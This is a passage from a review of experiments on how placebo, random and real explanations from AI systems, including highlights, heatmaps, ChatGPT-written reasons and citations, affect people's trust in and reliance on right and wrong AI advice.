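Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The Drawback of Insight*, showed 225 people 60 blurred photos, each with a label from a simulated AI classifier. Some participants saw only the label, such as "This is a trophy", and others saw a placebo explanation with it, "This is a trophy because it looks like a trophy." Participants rated how much they agreed with each label. Twelve of the labels were wrong, so the experiment could test whether placebo explanations make people worse at catching mistakes.

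The third group read about visible features, such as a gold-coloured cup and a white square base. The researchers had collected these features from 60 other people, who described what helped them recognise the objects in blurred photos. The real explanations therefore gave information about the picture but did not reflect how any classifier reached its decision.

Pias and colleagues mainly studied whether personality matters. People who were less comfortable with technology agreed more when there was no explanation, and so did people who scored high on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or low. Placebo and real explanations had similar effects in both cases. Comfort with technology raised agreement more when there was an explanation, by an estimated 0.21 for placebo explanations and 0.27 for real ones. This suggests these people were reacting more to the extra text than to its content.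 An average presence effect near zero could therefore hide a gain for some people and a loss for others.

Shymanski and colleagues cite this experiment as finding that placebo explanations "strongly improved agreement" over no explanation, but Pias and colleagues reported no such average effect. They also did not separate agreement with right and wrong labels, although their design would have allowed it, so their results cannot show whether the explanations changed how well people told the two apart.

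*Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva et al., 2023) reports results for each item, which makes the separation possible. In the study, 300 Americans rated ten statements about health from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). A simulated AI fact-checker then labelled each statement likely true or likely false, and participants rated the statement again. Five of the ten verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict. Another also saw a poor explanation, and a third saw a plausible one that ChatGPT had written to support the verdict, whether or not the verdict was right.

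Some of the poor explanations were off-topic, some supported the opposite conclusion and some were vague, so they were not pure placebos. The explanation for the false claim that a shower sobers you up was about soda. The explanation for the claim that women who live together have synchronised menstrual cycles was only that "more research is needed" to find the exact cause, which is much closer to a placebo.

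| Average share who moved towards the AI's verdict | Verdict only | Poor explanation | Plausible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five right verdicts | 60% | 61% | 66% |
| Five wrong verdicts | 55% | 59% | 72% |

Over half of the people moved towards the verdict even without an explanation, and adding a poor explanation made little difference on average. Plausible explanations had a larger effect, especially when the verdict was wrong. Compared with poor ones, they increased movement towards right verdicts by 5 points and towards wrong verdicts by 13. For three of the five statements with wrong verdicts, most people were right before they saw any verdict, but most were wrong after reading a plausible explanation.

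These shares only roughly measure acceptance, because the right and wrong verdicts concerned different statements, and someone who already firmly agrees with the AI has little room to move further. The comparison between groups is still fair, since every group saw the same statements and verdicts. That comparison shows that an informative explanation can do more harm than an empty one when its information is false.

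The averages for poor explanations also combine statements with different results. With the irrelevant text about soda, movement towards the wrong verdict was 41%, compared with 53% for the verdict alone. For the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack, the explanation vaguely mentioned "recent research", and movement rose from 66% to 79%. This fits the idea that people object to visibly wrong reasons but not to bland ones. But only the increase was significant, and only just (p = 0.044). Sergeeva and colleagues ran ten such comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. An appeal to research also adds some information, because it implies that evidence exists.

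Of the people who read poor explanations, 42% mentioned the poor quality in their comments, yet between 41% and 79% of the group moved towards the system's verdict, depending on the statement. Noticing that an explanation is bad evidently does not stop people from using the answer that comes with it. They may think, reasonably, that a system can give a right answer with a bad explanation.

Trust ratings correlated only weakly or moderately with how far people changed their minds, and the correlation was weakest for plausible explanations. Sergeeva and colleagues suggest that people rely on a system's reputation when its explanation is poor but judge a plausible argument on its merits, so someone can distrust the system and still find its argument convincing.

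### Effects by outcome

These experiments disagree less when their results are grouped by what the researchers measured. The mere presence of an explanation most clearly affected trust and acceptance in the nutrition app, where no choice was right or wrong. When people had to learn a task and then do it alone, only the content of the explanation helped. The table counts the poor explanations in Sergeeva and colleagues' study as placebos, and "None found" means only that a test found no significant difference.

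| Outcome | Experiment | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, any agreement | Eiband and colleagues | +70 points | +10 points |
| Trust, strong agreement | Eiband and colleagues | +30 points | +30 points |
| Trust, single question | Ooge and colleagues | None found | None found |
| Trust, average of several scales | Ooge and colleagues | None found | Higher with real (p = 0.013) |
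| Feeling of having understood | Eiband and colleagues | +60 points | −20 points |
| Satisfaction with the practice section | Shymanski and colleagues, Social Security | None found | None found |
| Satisfaction with the agent | Shymanski and colleagues, Social Security | Not measured | Equivalent within half a point |
| Choice of the recommended salad | Eiband and colleagues | +40 points | 0 |
| Acceptance of recommended exercises | Ooge and colleagues | Higher with placebo (p = 0.039) | Not reported |
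| Movement towards right verdicts | Sergeeva and colleagues | Less than +1 point | +5 points |
| Movement towards wrong verdicts | Sergeeva and colleagues | +4 points | +13 points |
| Error when choosing a pension age alone | Shymanski and colleagues, Social Security | 0.18 years worse (equivalent within half a year) | 0.53 years better |
| Score when solving chess puzzles alone | Shymanski and colleagues, chess | −0.008 | +0.027 |

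## Random highlights, misplaced heatmaps and irrelevant citations

An empty sentence such as "necessary for the algorithm" gives readers little to check. A highlight marks particular words or pixels as the ones that produced the answer, so readers can notice when a sham highlight makes no sense, and in some experiments they did.

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, trained a linear classifier to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. This simple model gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review, so faithful highlights are easy to make. They shaded the ten words with the largest weights in each review, using darker shades for larger weights. For the sham version, they shaded ten words at random.

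Neural networks that classify images have no fixed weight for each pixel. Many heatmap methods start instead from the gradient, which measures how much the score for a label would change if a pixel changed slightly. This can mislead when the score has levelled off, because a dog may be so obvious that no small change makes a difference. A method called integrated gradients starts from a blank image and adds up the gradients on the way to the real one:

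Contribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the real image, b is the blank one, S is the score for the label, and α runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (real). The contributions add up to the difference in score between the two images, and the heatmap colours each pixel by the size of its contribution. Chu, Roy and Andreas used this method in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) on a model that estimates people's ages from photos. Their sham heatmaps had the same colours, but the coloured blobs were near the edge of the photo, away from the face.

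Random highlights can be partly informative. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, highlighted four words in each tweet that a classifier had labelled offensive or not offensive. To check the highlights, they ran the classifier on those four words alone. With the truthful highlights, its label matched the one for the full tweet 98% of the time. With four random words, the labels still matched 74% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The tweets averaged 14 to 15 words, so four random words will often include one that affected the label.

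### Highlights that look wrong

Nourani and colleagues found the opposite of a placebo effect in an experiment with cat and dog photos. Sixty students reviewed 40 photos, each with a label from a simulated classifier that was right 95% of the time for some students and 70% for others. Some students saw only the labels. Others also saw red boxes, either over telling features such as the eyes, ears and snout, or over the background and nondescript patches of fur. The researchers drew the boxes by hand and first tested them on 14 people to make sure that the second kind looked senseless.

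The students then predicted whether the classifier would get each of 50 new photos right, and estimated its overall accuracy as a percentage. Those who had seen senseless boxes predicted fewer correct answers than those who had seen sensible boxes (p < 0.01) or none (p < 0.001). The type of explanation accounted for about 28% of the variation in these predictions, a large effect. It accounted for 13% of the variation in the overall estimates, and senseless boxes lowered these estimates significantly only in comparison with no boxes.

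Students who saw sensible boxes thought no better of the classifier than students who saw only its label, and bad boxes lowered students' opinion of it. The presence effect was therefore negative, and the content effect did little more than cancel it out.

The sham was easy to spot in this experiment because the students knew what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and after each photo they had to rate how well the boxes explained the label. They also didn't need the classifier, since they could see the right answer themselves, so the experiment does not show whether senseless boxes would make people follow advice less often.

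Papenmeier and colleagues did measure this. Their participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then saw the same tweets again with a classifier's labels and could change their answers. They also filled in a trust questionnaire with a five-point scale. The analysis covered 286 people in nine groups, one for each combination of three classifiers and truthful, random or no highlights. The table gives the results for the two better classifiers. The switching rate is how often people changed their answer when their first answer differed from the classifier's label.

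| Classifier and measure | No highlights | Random | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate: stated trust | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 97% accurate: switched to a right label | 26% | 19% | 32% |
| 97% accurate: switched to a wrong label | 6% | 17% | 36% |
| 76% accurate: stated trust | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 76% accurate: switched to a right label | 33% | 19% | 27% |
| 76% accurate: switched to a wrong label | 11% | 13% | 12% |

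People reported trusting the more accurate classifier equally with random and truthful highlights, but they followed it more often when the highlights were truthful.

However, following the classifier more often was not an improvement. People without highlights switched to right labels about four times as often as to wrong ones, while people with either kind of highlight switched to right and wrong labels about equally often. The figures for wrong labels are uncertain, because this classifier made only about one mistake in each set of 15 tweets and each group had roughly 30 people. Still, the group without highlights also had the widest gap between right and wrong switches with the 76% classifier.

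With that weaker classifier, random highlights significantly lowered stated trust, while truthful ones did not. The random highlights also seem to have made people more critical. When a person's first answer and the classifier's label were both wrong, people with random highlights corrected themselves 19% of the time, compared with 5% of people without highlights. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to a system's reasons after seeing it make several mistakes. That would explain why random highlights lowered trust more for the classifier that erred more often, though the study did not measure attention.

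### When readers cannot judge the highlight

Random highlights had a different effect in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, where people had little idea what a good reason would look like. Participants who tried to spot fakes among 20 reviews without help were right 51.1% of the time, no better than chance. The classifier was right 87% of the time, partly because it used cues that few people would think of. Fake reviews, for example, tend to give fewer details about the hotel's layout.

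Each version of the task had 80 participants. Those who saw the classifier's prediction with a random heatmap followed it 73.4% of the time, compared with 78.7% for those who saw the real heatmap (p < 0.001). Both groups followed it significantly more often than people who saw the prediction alone. This last group was 61.9% accurate, which implies they followed the classifier roughly 62% to 66% of the time, assuming they accepted at least half of its wrong predictions, and accepted wrong predictions no more often than right ones. On this estimate, the presence effect was 7 to 12 points and the content effect was 5, so more than half of the heatmap's influence came from having some shaded words to look at.

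The real heatmap contained information that people could use. One participant noticed that a fake review in the training examples had many highlighted occurrences of "my", and looked for the same pattern in other reviews. People in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but the difference was not significant with the real heatmap, so there is no clear evidence that it helped them spot the classifier's mistakes. The difference was significant with the random heatmap (p = 0.015), though that doesn't show that random highlights work better, because nobody tested the two gaps against each other.

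Because the classifier was so much better than the participants, following it more often was bound to improve their answers.

Chu and colleagues' experiment with photos of faces is harder to fit into this pattern. The corner of a photo obviously doesn't reveal a person's age, so the sham heatmaps should have made people trust the model less. The 1,058 participants guessed people's ages on their own, with the model's guess, or with the model's guess and one of three kinds of heatmap. One kind was real and another was random. The third came from a different model, which the researchers had trained on photos whose background brightness indicated the person's age, so it often highlighted the background as well as the face.

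| What people saw | Average error in years | Rating of the heatmap, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Photo only | 10.0 | – |
| Model's guess | 8.4 | – |
| Model's guess with real heatmap | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Model's guess with heatmap from the other model | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Model's guess with random heatmap | 8.7 | 4.71 |

None of the heatmaps significantly changed people's accuracy or how close they stayed to the model's guess, even when that guess was poor. Giving the model a name (Pat) and a picture reduced the average error to 8.0 years, as much as the real heatmap did. The ratings suggest that people found even random heatmaps fairly reasonable, but the same question also asked how easy the explanations were to understand, so a blob in a corner could have rated well because it was easy to understand.

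These results don't rule out an effect of the heatmaps. Given the confidence intervals, random heatmaps could have moved people's guesses almost 1.5 years further from the model's, and real ones could have moved them about a year closer. Those shifts would equal 30% to 40% of the usual distance between people's guesses and the model's.

Some participants noticed the problem and gave the model less weight because it "was picking inaccurate locations". Another wrote that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features but the ages sound mostly correct". That reaction is sensible, because people guessing without the model were wrong by ten years on average, so a model that guessed better was worth using even if its heatmap was nonsense.

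### A random reason in good prose

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to make random attributions look reasonable. Their 80 participants read the lyrics of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, heard 20 seconds of each song, and guessed whether it had come first or last. They then saw predictions from a supposed AI, which were wrong half the time, and could change their answers. Half of the participants also saw an explanation for each prediction. To produce these, the researchers picked a random line of the lyrics and told ChatGPT that it had influenced the prediction most.

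Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw none. But those who saw explanations reported more trust, scoring −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. If both differences are real, the explanations increased people's reported trust in the AI but made them less likely to switch to its answer.

The evidence for either difference is weak. The gap between 7 and 10 could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.6), and only 31 people answered the trust questions. The group with explanations had also done better before seeing any predictions (70% right against 63%), so its members had less reason to change their minds. Since nobody received a real explanation, the experiment can't measure the content effect.

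Most of the 23 participants who answered questions about the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible. Several explanations included praise for the singer's delivery or the song's tempo. Participants knew that the AI had received only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics, but nobody pointed out the mismatch. To notice it, they would have had to compare the explanations with what they knew about the system as well as with the song.

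### True but irrelevant charts

A display can also mislead people when every fact in it is correct. To test this, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a deliberately racist and sexist model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the US bar exam. Its only rule was that Black men fail and everyone else passes. The rule was right for 93.7% of candidates because most people pass. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right for 94.8%.

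The 83 participants reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. All of them saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model. One group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. Another group saw those statistics, along with charts of how the candidate compared with others and short profiles of three similar candidates. Those profiles gave the candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide the rule. The charts covered every feature in the data, which implied that the model used them all.

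People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. The study's measure of overreliance was also higher for them, at 89.3% of errors compared with 75.3%. They scored 25.3 on the trust questionnaire, compared with 16.8 for those who saw the least. They were more satisfied with the information they received.

The extra information also made the model seem fairer on race. On a seven-point scale, people with the sparsest display gave it 3.9, while the other two groups both gave it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the sparsest display mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either other group, but nobody in any group worked out the rule.

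This is good evidence of a presence effect on both trust and reliance, although the groups were small. The cause is less clear. The fullest display differed from the others in both content and length, so people may have found the charts convincing or given up on reading them all. Correll and colleagues had no group with a useful explanation, such as a list of how much each feature influenced the prediction, so they did not test whether people can recognise the discrimination when a display reveals it.

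Lai and Tan found a similar effect with a single number. People followed the hotel-review classifier more often when told, falsely, that it was about 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy, even though 50% accuracy should have made its predictions worthless. Adding that the classifier "is correct 5 out of 10 times" cut acceptance by about 10% (p < 0.001), to roughly the same level as with no accuracy statement.

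### Citations that few people check

Chatbots often add numbered links to web pages to their answers. Readers can test a citation, unlike a heatmap, by opening the page and seeing whether it supports the answer. Until they do, an irrelevant citation looks the same as a relevant one.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some people, the citations were the top results of a web search on the answer. For others, they were links from earlier participants' questions. Even the relevant links were not faithful explanations, because the system found them after the chatbot had written its answer.

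People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with relevant ones. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their main results group random and relevant citations together when comparing them with no citations. When comparing one, five and no citations, they also treat more than 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so they probably overstate how certain the difference is.

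Participants could hold the mouse over a citation's number to see its web address. They did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations (p = 0.38). This fits the idea that a sham explanation stops raising trust once someone examines it. But people chose which citations to check, and those who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to look. An experiment that told a random half of participants to check would test whether checking itself lowers trust.

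Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger preregistered experiment with 4,927 American adults. They showed people AI-written answers from Google on nine topics, including gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding reference links made people trust the answers more and more willing to share them. Broken, invalid or made-up links had the same effect as valid ones. The increase was larger among people with less education.

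Citations therefore raised trust in both experiments, but bad citations raised it less than good ones in only one of them. The kind of bad citation may explain the difference. A link taken from a stranger's question is likely to be about a different subject, and its address can show that. An invented link can have an address that matches the topic, so the reader has to open it to find the problem.

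### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

The researchers in these experiments made their shams on purpose. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that well-meaning developers can produce something similar by accident. "Saliency map" is another name for a heatmap. If the map reflects what the model has learned, it should change when the model loses that knowledge. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways:

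- Random weights: they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compared the new maps with the originals.
- Random labels: they shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights the broad regions that matter to a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation failed. It also uses gradients, but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes in a picture without a trained model.

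In integrated gradients maps, randomising the network's top layers soon scrambled which pixels counted for a label and which counted against it, but the outline of a bird remained visible. Someone judging by eye could easily mistake a map from a randomised network for a real explanation. For this reason, Adebayo and colleagues warn against relying on visual inspection.

Such a map may be harder to notice than random highlights, because an outline of a dog looks like a good reason for the label "dog". A faithful map can also look wrong. Nourani and colleagues point out that a classifier might really use a patch of grass in the background, in which case their "senseless" boxes would be faithful. The students in their study could judge only whether a highlight made sense to a human. Readers who judge maps this way will mark down a faithful map of a strange model and accept an unfaithful map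 that outlines the right object.

Later work has questioned how much the tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. In a photo with one object, maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight that object because there is little else to highlight. When pictures had several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed.

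The way researchers compare two maps can also change whether a heatmap seems to depend on the model. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one common similarity score because Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that such scores can stay deceptively high, since some structure from the image survives the randomisation. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), researchers randomised the whole model, and its built-in heatmaps still had a similarity of 0.963 to the originals on one measure, where 1 means identical. That suggests the heatmaps barely depend on the model. But when the researchers compared only the most important tenth of each image, the overlap was 0.109, about what chance would produce, which suggests the heatmaps depend on the model almost completely.

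Some newer methods and applications still do badly on the tests. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduced SplitLRP, whose maps stayed almost identical (similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00) when the researchers randomised the last three feed-forward layers of a network. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, tested SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image. After the researchers randomised the final classifier, SmoothGrad's maps still had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues had found that shuffling the labels changed SmoothGrad's maps substantially, so a good result on one test and model doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

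Passing the tests does not make a heatmap useful either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can depend on the model and still give people no information that helps with their task. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad map as well. The increase from adding the map was not significant. The experiment did not include a sham map, but the real one added little benefit for a sham to match.

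### When people notice a sham

The results look less contradictory when the experiments are grouped by whether readers could tell what a good reason would look like.

| Experiment | Sham | Could readers judge it? | Compared with less or no explanation | Compared with the real version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nourani and colleagues | Boxes on the background | Yes, at a glance | Lower estimates of accuracy | Lower estimates from predictions |
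| Papenmeier and colleagues, 76% classifier | Random words in tweets | Yes, at a glance | Lower stated trust | Lower stated trust |
| Chu and colleagues | Blobs away from the face | Yes, at a glance | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Spillner and colleagues | Random lyric, written up by ChatGPT | Partly | Fewer switched, higher stated trust (both uncertain) | Not tested |
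| Ding and colleagues | Links from other questions | Only by checking | No higher trust when checked | Lower trust |
| Li and Aral | Invalid or invented links | Only by checking | Higher trust | No difference |
| Lai and Tan | Random words in hotel reviews | Hardly | Higher acceptance | Lower acceptance |
| Correll and colleagues | True but irrelevant charts | Hardly | Higher trust and agreement | Not tested |

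Sham explanations lowered readers' opinion of the system or made no clear difference when readers could judge them at a glance. They usually raised trust or acceptance when readers couldn't judge them, or when doing so took an extra step that few people took. The 97% accurate classifier in the tweet experiment only partly fits this pattern, because random highlights lowered stated trust in it but also seemed to lead more people to wrong labels.

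People who notice that an explanation is a sham may still follow the advice, as some did in the age-guessing experiment and in Sergeeva and colleagues' study of health statements.

This pattern comes from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways, including what they measured, so it is only a plausible hypothesis. To test it directly, researchers could, for example, teach half of the participants how fake hotel reviews differ from genuine ones, then show everyone the same random highlights. If the hypothesis is right, the highlights should raise acceptance less among the people who had the lesson.

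If it holds, placebo explanations are most dangerous when people most want an explanation. A heatmap is of little use to someone who can already tell a cat from a dog. People do need help when they can't tell a fake review from a genuine one, but then they are also poorly placed to notice that the highlighted words are random.

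## How real explanations can raise acceptance of wrong advice

Random highlights made people follow a hotel-review classifier more often, and real explanations can have a similar effect. An explanation that helps people judge advice should lead them to accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, but if they respond mainly to the presence of an explanation, they will accept more of both.

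Most experiments on this question have no placebo arm, so they can't separate the effect of having an explanation from the effect of its content. When people accept more wrong advice because it comes with an explanation, the cause could be the mere presence of the explanation or a persuasive but false argument in it. But these experiments can show whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong or only make them agree more often.

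### Advice from an AI no better than its users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, surveyed earlier experiments reporting that explanations improved people's decisions, including Lai and Tan's. In these experiments, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so people could score higher simply by following it more often. To test whether explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes, Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

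Some participants judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative. Others answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions right. Some people worked alone, others saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was usually a set of highlighted words that supported the AI's label. For the LSAT, it was a short argument that the researchers had written or adapted from a textbook. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

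On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time when working alone and 89% of the time with the recommendation and confidence score. When highlights for the recommended label were added, accuracy was 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks.

The averages don't show that, on the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A beer review has only two possible labels, so lower accuracy when the AI was wrong means people accepted more of its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues didn't test these changes for significance, and each person saw only seven or eight wrong recommendations.

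Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw explanations were 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious mistakes taught people to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also analysed how a sample of participants described using the AI. Of those who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning.

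### Separating agreement from judgement

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from the language model GPT-5.1, which was right about 12 and wrong about 4. Everyone saw the model's overall verdict. Some also saw separate verdicts based on the photos and on the technical details, some also saw a written explanation, and some saw both.

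| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination, in points | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 | 63.1% |
| With written explanation | 71.8% | 60.0% | 11.8 | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues call the last column "appropriate reliance". Raees and Papangelis use that term for telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference, but here it only means the share of correct decisions. Since the model was right 75% of the time:

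Correct decisions = 0.75 × right advice accepted + 0.25 × wrong advice rejected

People accepted right advice 9.6 points more often with the fullest display than with the sparsest, which added 7.2 points to the share of correct decisions. They rejected wrong advice 8.4 points less often, which took away 2.1 points and left a net gain of 5.1. If they had accepted right and wrong advice alike 9.6 points more often, the gain would have been 4.8 points, so almost none of the actual gain required better judgement.

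Mishra and colleagues express this as a slope of −0.88, meaning that for each one-point rise in people's acceptance of right advice, their rejection of wrong advice fell by 0.88 points. A uniform rise in agreement would give a slope of −1. At −3, the extra mistakes would cancel out the gain in accuracy. The slope would have been positive if the fuller displays had helped people catch errors as well as accept good advice.

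If the model had been right about only a quarter of the cars, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered the share of correct decisions by 3.9 points.

The experiment doesn't rule out an improvement in discrimination. Discrimination rose by only 1.2 points, but each person saw just four wrong verdicts, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −9 to +11 points.

Taken alone, the written explanations look more selective. They raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007) and of wrong advice from 60.0% to 62.3% (p = 0.52). But these two effects did not differ significantly (p = 0.4), so this is weak evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

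The separate verdicts more clearly raised acceptance of wrong advice, from 58.1% to 64.2% (p = 0.04). Nearly all of the increase came from cars whose photo and technical verdicts agreed, for which acceptance of wrong advice rose from 62.5% to 75.0%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the model was equally accurate whether or not the two verdicts agreed, but participants couldn't know this. Agreement between two assessments is often a good reason for confidence, but here both came from the same language model and could share its mistakes.

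### Answers from a language model

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional language model called Theta suggested answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with a supporting explanation written by ChatGPT, some with links to sources, and some with both.

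| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw only the answer. Explanations raised acceptance of both. Acceptance rose more for right answers, but it had less room to rise for wrong ones, and the researchers reported no significant difference between the two increases.

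Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. Responses with explanations scored 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so participants apparently couldn't tell from the quality of an explanation whether the answer was right. When the answer was wrong, explanations made people more confident in their final decision and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

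These explanations gave reasons for an answer but did not describe how the model had reached it. Users may not make that distinction. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT in an earlier study, nine took at least some of its explanations as partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers.

### Charts that should have exposed the errors

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) designed explanations to make mistakes easier to notice. Their 218 participants read six CVs, saw an algorithm's suitability score for each applicant, and gave their own rating from 0 to 100. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a chart of how five features affected each score. For one of the inaccurate scores, the chart showed the applicant's final grade as a strong disadvantage, although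 the CV showed it was above average.

Instead, people who saw the charts stayed closer to the bad scores than people who did not (p = 0.003), while the charts made no significant difference for the accurate scores. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, although the researchers had raised the possibility in their preregistration.

Participants noticed that something was wrong. Their ratings differed from the bad scores by an average of 27 points, and from the accurate ones by 15. They also said the bad scores matched their expectations less, and people who found the scores more surprising trusted the algorithm less. Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted that the charts would increase this surprise, but found no such effect.

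Surprise accounted for less than half of the difference between 27 and 15 points. The mediation analysis behind this estimate can't establish what caused what, because people reported their surprise and their trust at the same time. The researchers suggest that the scores also acted as anchors, since people tend to adjust too little from a number they have seen.

The charts made people feel they understood the algorithm better (3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58 without charts). But people who saw charts did not rate it as more competent or say they trusted it more.

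### Three accounts of overreliance

One account is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence, because a system that gives reasons seems to know what it is doing. If so, explanations should raise acceptance of both right and wrong advice, even when they are empty or unreadable. Eiband and colleagues' results with a nutrition app fit this account. The job-applicant experiment fits it less well, because the charts influenced people without making the algorithm seem more competent. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the charts as a sign of openness, but the study did not measure whether they did.

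Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In simplified form, someone will check if:

Chance that the AI is wrong × value of catching the mistake > cost of checking

In this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes the AI's advice easier to check. Explanations should therefore help most with tasks that are hard to do alone, and overreliance should fall when people have more to gain from being right. A placebo explanation does not make checking easier, so overreliance should be the same as with no explanation.

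This account explains why explanations often fail to help, but not why they sometimes make people accept more wrong advice. Explanations would also have to make the AI seem more likely to be right, and the cue account explains why they might. Both accounts could therefore be partly right.

A third possibility is that people accept an explanation because it confirms what they already believed. If so, explanations should raise acceptance most when the advice matches the reader's first guess. Kim and colleagues' results give this little support. The wrong answers were more popular to begin with, but explanations raised acceptance of right answers at least as much as acceptance of wrong ones. However, their experiment did not test this directly, because participants did not answer before seeing Theta's suggestion.

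Sergeeva and colleagues recorded what people thought at first, and found that plausible explanations led many of them to abandon correct initial views. This is stronger evidence against confirmation as the main cause.

### When explanations reduce overreliance

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants worked out which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could find the mistake.

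In the first study, with 340 people, the drawn route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. This fits the effort-based account, because checking a route through a small maze takes only a little less effort than finding the exit.

The second study comes closest to distinguishing between the accounts. In it, another 170 people saw the same route written out as a list of directions, which took more work to follow.

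| Account | Drawn route, compared with no explanation | Written directions, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cue to competence | More overreliance | More overreliance |
| Cost of checking | Less overreliance | Little change |
| Confirmation | Depends on the person's first guess | Same as the drawn route |
| Result in large mazes | Less overreliance | No difference found |

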